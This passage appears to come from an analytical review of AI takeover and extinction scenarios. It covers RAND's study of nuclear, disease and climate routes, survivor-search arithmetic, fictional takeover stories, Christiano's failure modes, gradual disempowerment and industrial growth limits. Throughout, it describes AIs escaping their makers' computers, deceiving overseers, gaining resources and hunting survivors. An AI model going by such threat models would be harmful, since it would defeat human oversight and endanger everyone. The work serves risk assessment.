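Readers made the more basic objection that titotal had measured how fast people were making progress, which is weak evidence about a superintelligence. The objection is fair, because titotal had mainly considered the next decade or so and assumed no sudden leap in AI. The 60-year figure was therefore not an estimate for the case that worries Yudkowsky. But the history still counts against the idea that such an AI could skip the experiments.

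Another reader thought the material didn't matter, since an AI could use highly engineered bacteria instead of diamond. Someone replied with an analogy in which Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer tells her the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. The replier's point was that Alice may be right, but her listeners should trust her a little less. A defender of Yudkowsky objected that the prediction had always been that the ship would be sabotaged, and the boilers were just one way to do it.

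The critic's argument is slightly stronger. If people chose an example because it was their clearest, its failure should lower everyone's confidence somewhat, and by more if few other examples remain. Nanotechnology hasn't failed in that sense, since nobody has shown it to be impossible. Switching to bacteria also changes what the AI has to predict. Bacteria already copy themselves, so nobody would have to invent an assembler, but the AI would have to account for immune systems, doctors and evolution.

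### Disease, nuclear war and the climate

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, covers three more familiar threats: nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then used the three threats to try to disprove it.

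Nuclear war was the least promising of the three. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the ways RAND thought an AI might start one: a government might give it a role in launch decisions, or it might deceive the people who make them or break into the systems that carry them out. But even if it fired all 12,000-plus warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Even perfect prediction wouldn't help, because it wouldn't increase the number of warheads. A nuclear war would also be nearly impossible to correct once it began, and it could easily destroy the power stations that the AI needed.

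RAND took disease more seriously. It couldn't determine whether an AI was likely to cause extinction this way, but it couldn't rule it out. Extinction is much harder to cause than catastrophe. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. An AI would have to predict how a disease would behave in billions of people, which no laboratory test can fully show. It would also have to predict how governments and frightened communities would respond, including the communities that would cut themselves off.

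Knowing the averages is not enough to ensure extinction. If 500 isolated groups each have a 1 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is over 99 percent. Being able to approach thousands of people makes it easier for an AI to find one helper, but having many groups to eliminate makes it harder for the AI to succeed against all of them.

The AI could overcome this by correcting its mistakes. If it searched for survivors, and each search found 90 percent of the remaining groups, four searches would leave about a 5 percent chance that any of the 500 groups was still there. This would require little foresight, but it would require machines that could search the whole world, along with electricity and spare parts, after the people who used to provide them were dead. RAND thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down first.

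RAND judged that ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. RAND called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

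This route needs less prediction than any so far. Scientists can calculate average temperature reasonably well from how much heat comes in and how much gets out, even though nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead. If an AI underestimated how much gas it needed, it could release more. The obstacle is that people would notice, because a few hundred million tonnes is more than the combined weight of all the cars the world makes in a year, and the gases would show up in routine measurements of the air. An AI that could run an industry of that size against the opposition of every government would already have taken over.

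RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing it;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and didn't discover what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Only the third depends mainly on predicting people, and the second and fourth depend mostly on equipment. Vermeer accepts that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

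The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, objected in a reply called *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gives no reason why a far more intelligent system would keep to these three methods. That is a reasonable complaint about the study's reassuring tone, but one reader asked what other method the Observatory had in mind. RAND itself noted that a capable enemy might combine methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone.

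### Two stories of how it might happen

Two well-known works describe a whole takeover, from the AI's first escape to human extinction. One is the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, which follows an AI called Sable. The other is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In one of its two endings, people slow AI development and keep control. The table follows the other ending.

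| | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI gets free | It secretly copies itself out of the company's computers | Its makers find signs that it is deceiving them but keep using it, for fear of falling behind China |
| How it gains resources | It steals and earns money, and uses helpers who may not know whom they work for | Governments give it factories, robots and a military role |
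| How people die | An engineered disease leaves the survivors dependent on AI, and they die later as it transforms the planet | An engineered disease kills nearly everyone and drones find the rest |
| What the story leaves unexplained | How to design the disease, and almost all the technology of the ending | How to design the disease, and how AI research advances so quickly |

The early steps in both stories use existing means. Neither story explains how its AI designs a disease that behaves as intended across the world, though publishing a working method would be irresponsible.

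The book relies much more on unknown technology towards the end. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the technologies used in the last chapter of the story and calls them all speculative "in a sense". These include artificial ribosomes, a natural poison carried by drones smaller than insects, computers the size of stars, and machinery that runs so hot that it boils the oceans. The authors say it doesn't really matter how close to the physical limits an AI could get. For human survival, they are right, because people have already lost by that point in the story.

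In *AI 2027*, the killing comes later, after the AI has its own industry and robots to run it. This makes the scenario easier to believe in one respect, because the AI could have tried something else if the disease had killed half as many people as planned. The most important prediction comes earlier, when the AI has to judge what it can get two rival governments to hand over. It can watch how they respond and adjust.

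### Takeover by ordinary means

Several writers think an AI could take over without any unknown technology. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that it wouldn't need to be smarter than us. Training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimated that the computers used to train the first AI as capable as a person could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. He thought that if the copies worked together, they could earn money, break into computers, recruit people and set up bases that the authorities couldn't easily reach.

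This plan needs about as much foresight as a large country does, and most of its steps can be retried. The number of copies is based on a guess about how much computing the training would take, so it could be far too high or too low. The bigger question is whether the copies would all cooperate against us. Kraus's point about conspiracies applies strongly to one with hundreds of millions of members.

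The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI systems can't make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, escaping oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. They are getting better at some of these. During tests in 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real outside systems.

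An AI might use robots to act in the physical world. RAND warned policymakers that millions of robots in ordinary use could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, and in another RAND scenario an AI controls robots and drones as well as water and power supplies. An AI that took over existing robots would need to understand their software, which it could study and test, but it wouldn't have to predict any new physics. The robots would still need charging and repair. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical work will pass through three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and later uses nanotechnology. If the stages came in that order, an AI would already control most of the economy before it needed Drexler's machines, and could spend years developing them.

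Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control. In the slower one, people train AI to improve things they can measure, such as profits or the number of reported crimes, which only approximate what they want. A society run by such systems gradually becomes impossible to steer. In the faster one, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them gain it. Then, during a war, a disaster or a major technical failure, many of them stop cooperating at once, and people can't recover.

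The systems in the faster version only need to be in important positions when a crisis arrives, and over a few decades one almost certainly will. They don't have to predict or cause it. This is a policy in the sense used earlier, not a plan, so the forecast horizon hardly limits it. Christiano's version does need many systems to turn against humans at about the same time, which is more likely if they are all copies of a few models.

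*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could disempower people without plotting to do so. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would need people less if AI took over these roles. A government that gets most of its money from AI companies has less reason to please its citizens, as is already the case with some governments that live on oil revenue. Each change could be legal and profitable, and together they could leave people with no influence over what happens to them.

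On this account the AI needs no foresight, but people would need some to see where the small changes were leading. A natural objection is that they would have years to notice, with votes, property and perhaps honest AI advisers to help them. The paper's answer is that those who hold back lose out to competitors. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. That is a serious problem, but governments have sometimes solved similar problems, for instance by banning child labour, and they did so while voters and workers still had power.

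### From losing control to dying

None of these accounts of ordinary takeover has to end in extinction. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. People could be alive and well fed in such a situation, at least for a time.

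The Existential Risk Observatory thinks RAND was wrong to ignore this difference. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. Once an AI was in control, it could kill the remaining people by any method and at any pace.

Forcing a surrender would be harder for an AI than the Dutch example suggests. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could bomb the next city. Thousands had died in the fighting elsewhere, and the Dutch government escaped to London and continued the war from there. An AI would need to make a comparable threat everywhere. Even so, taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction, and it would remove the two hardest parts of RAND's scenarios, which were staying hidden and killing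 every survivor at the first attempt.

The remaining question is why an AI in control would kill people or let them die. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and an 11 percent chance that most humans die because of one. So he thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people, which would still fall short of extinction. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can be very worried about takeover without expecting it to cause extinction.

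An AI might kill people because they could still threaten it, above all by building a rival AI. This reason would be strongest just after a takeover and would fade as the AI grew more powerful. People might also die of neglect if the AI diverted the machinery that grows and delivers their food to other uses. Or they might die from side effects of the AI's activities, as in the book's ending.

An AI's industry could kill everyone as a side effect by heating the Earth, since all the energy an industry uses ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, and humanity now uses around 18 terawatts of power. By a rough calculation, if the AI's industry produced half as much heat as the Earth absorbs, from fusion for example, the average temperature would rise by about 30 degrees, before counting any effects of extra water vapour. Getting from 18 terawatts to 60,000 takes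 fewer than 12 doublings. RAND found that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident, but this one could, because the AI would only have to keep expanding its industry without caring about the consequences. It wouldn't have to want anyone dead or predict anything about people.

Whether industry on that scale would drive humans extinct depends on what the AI would have to give up to spare us. Eight billion people need about 0.8 terawatts of food energy, a tiny amount for such an industry. Land is a larger sacrifice, since farming uses more than a third of it, and the planet would also have to stay cool. An AI with even a slight wish to keep people alive might accept those limits or move its hottest industry into space, but an AI without that wish would have no reason to. Which we should expect depends on what AI systems will want, and we can't learn that by studying prediction.

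### Estimating how long the technology would take

The scenarios that rely on unknown technology all leave out how long it would take to develop. Epoch AI's July 2026 proposal is meant to estimate this. Epoch AI suggests studying, for example, a space probe that could land near another star, build copies of itself and send them on. The AIs developing the technology might be as good as remote human workers, with each needing one high-end chip to run.

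Epoch AI complains that people have mostly not studied which technologies could be built. Economists ask how fast output would grow, but you can't tell from a tenfold rise in output whether anyone could build nanotechnology. Others point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which proves that physical things can multiply quickly but not that factories can. Epoch AI would rather follow the example of the writer Arthur C. Clarke, who worked out that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals to nearly the whole world, about 19 years before it happened.

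For nanotechnology, such an estimate might begin with invented figures, assuming that a useful assembler needs 10,000 different reactions, that each needs about 200 trials, as in the Canadian experiments, and that a trial takes an hour. The work would then take two million hours, which is 228 years on one microscope or 83 days on a thousand. If the AI could predict nine reactions out of ten well enough to skip the trials, a thousand microscopes would finish in about eight days. This leaves out everything that comes after the reactions, such as fitting the parts together. But it reduces the dispute to two questions that people could investigate, which are how many trials good prediction would save and how quickly an AI could get hold of a thousand microscopes.

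Epoch AI's one public example is a solar power study by Damon Binder, a physicist who studies catastrophic risks at the funder Coefficient Giving. The study appears in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. How fast his system could reproduce itself depends on its energy payback time, the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into making it. Today's solar panels take about a year, largely because manufacturers build them to last 25 years.

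Binder designs panels to last for one year. They are plastic films about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and pin down with steel staples. Iron batteries store power for the night. With power lines 1,000 km long, the system repays its energy in 10.4 days. If all the energy went into building more of it, the system would grow exponentially and double every

10.4 × ln 2 ≈ 7.2 days.

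Counting the energy needed to build the factories as well raises the figure to 13 days, and delays in construction and production raise it to 16. Binder gets doubling times of between ten days and a month for all four of his designs, even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

This result is valuable because it doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. Binder sets nanotechnology aside in his main calculation, but observes that it would also take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it long distances. Only a system that used power where and when it was generated might double in several days.

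The result is also an upper limit on speed, not a forecast. It covers only energy, and Binder says that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, could slow the whole expansion. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses ordinary data on American industry and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Covering all the world's land with Binder's panels would yield around 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's 18. That would take four and a half months at 16 days a doubling, and more than eight years at one doubling a year. Some materials would run short on the way, starting with caesium and iodine.

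Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. Someone who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder also allows for decades of engineering advances without estimating how long a given number of AIs would take to make them, which is the estimate Epoch AI most wanted. His batteries, for example, need a catalyst that lasts a year, but so far researchers have shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours. However fast the AIs could think, somebody would have to run the catalyst for a year to be sure, or find a reliable way to make it age faster.
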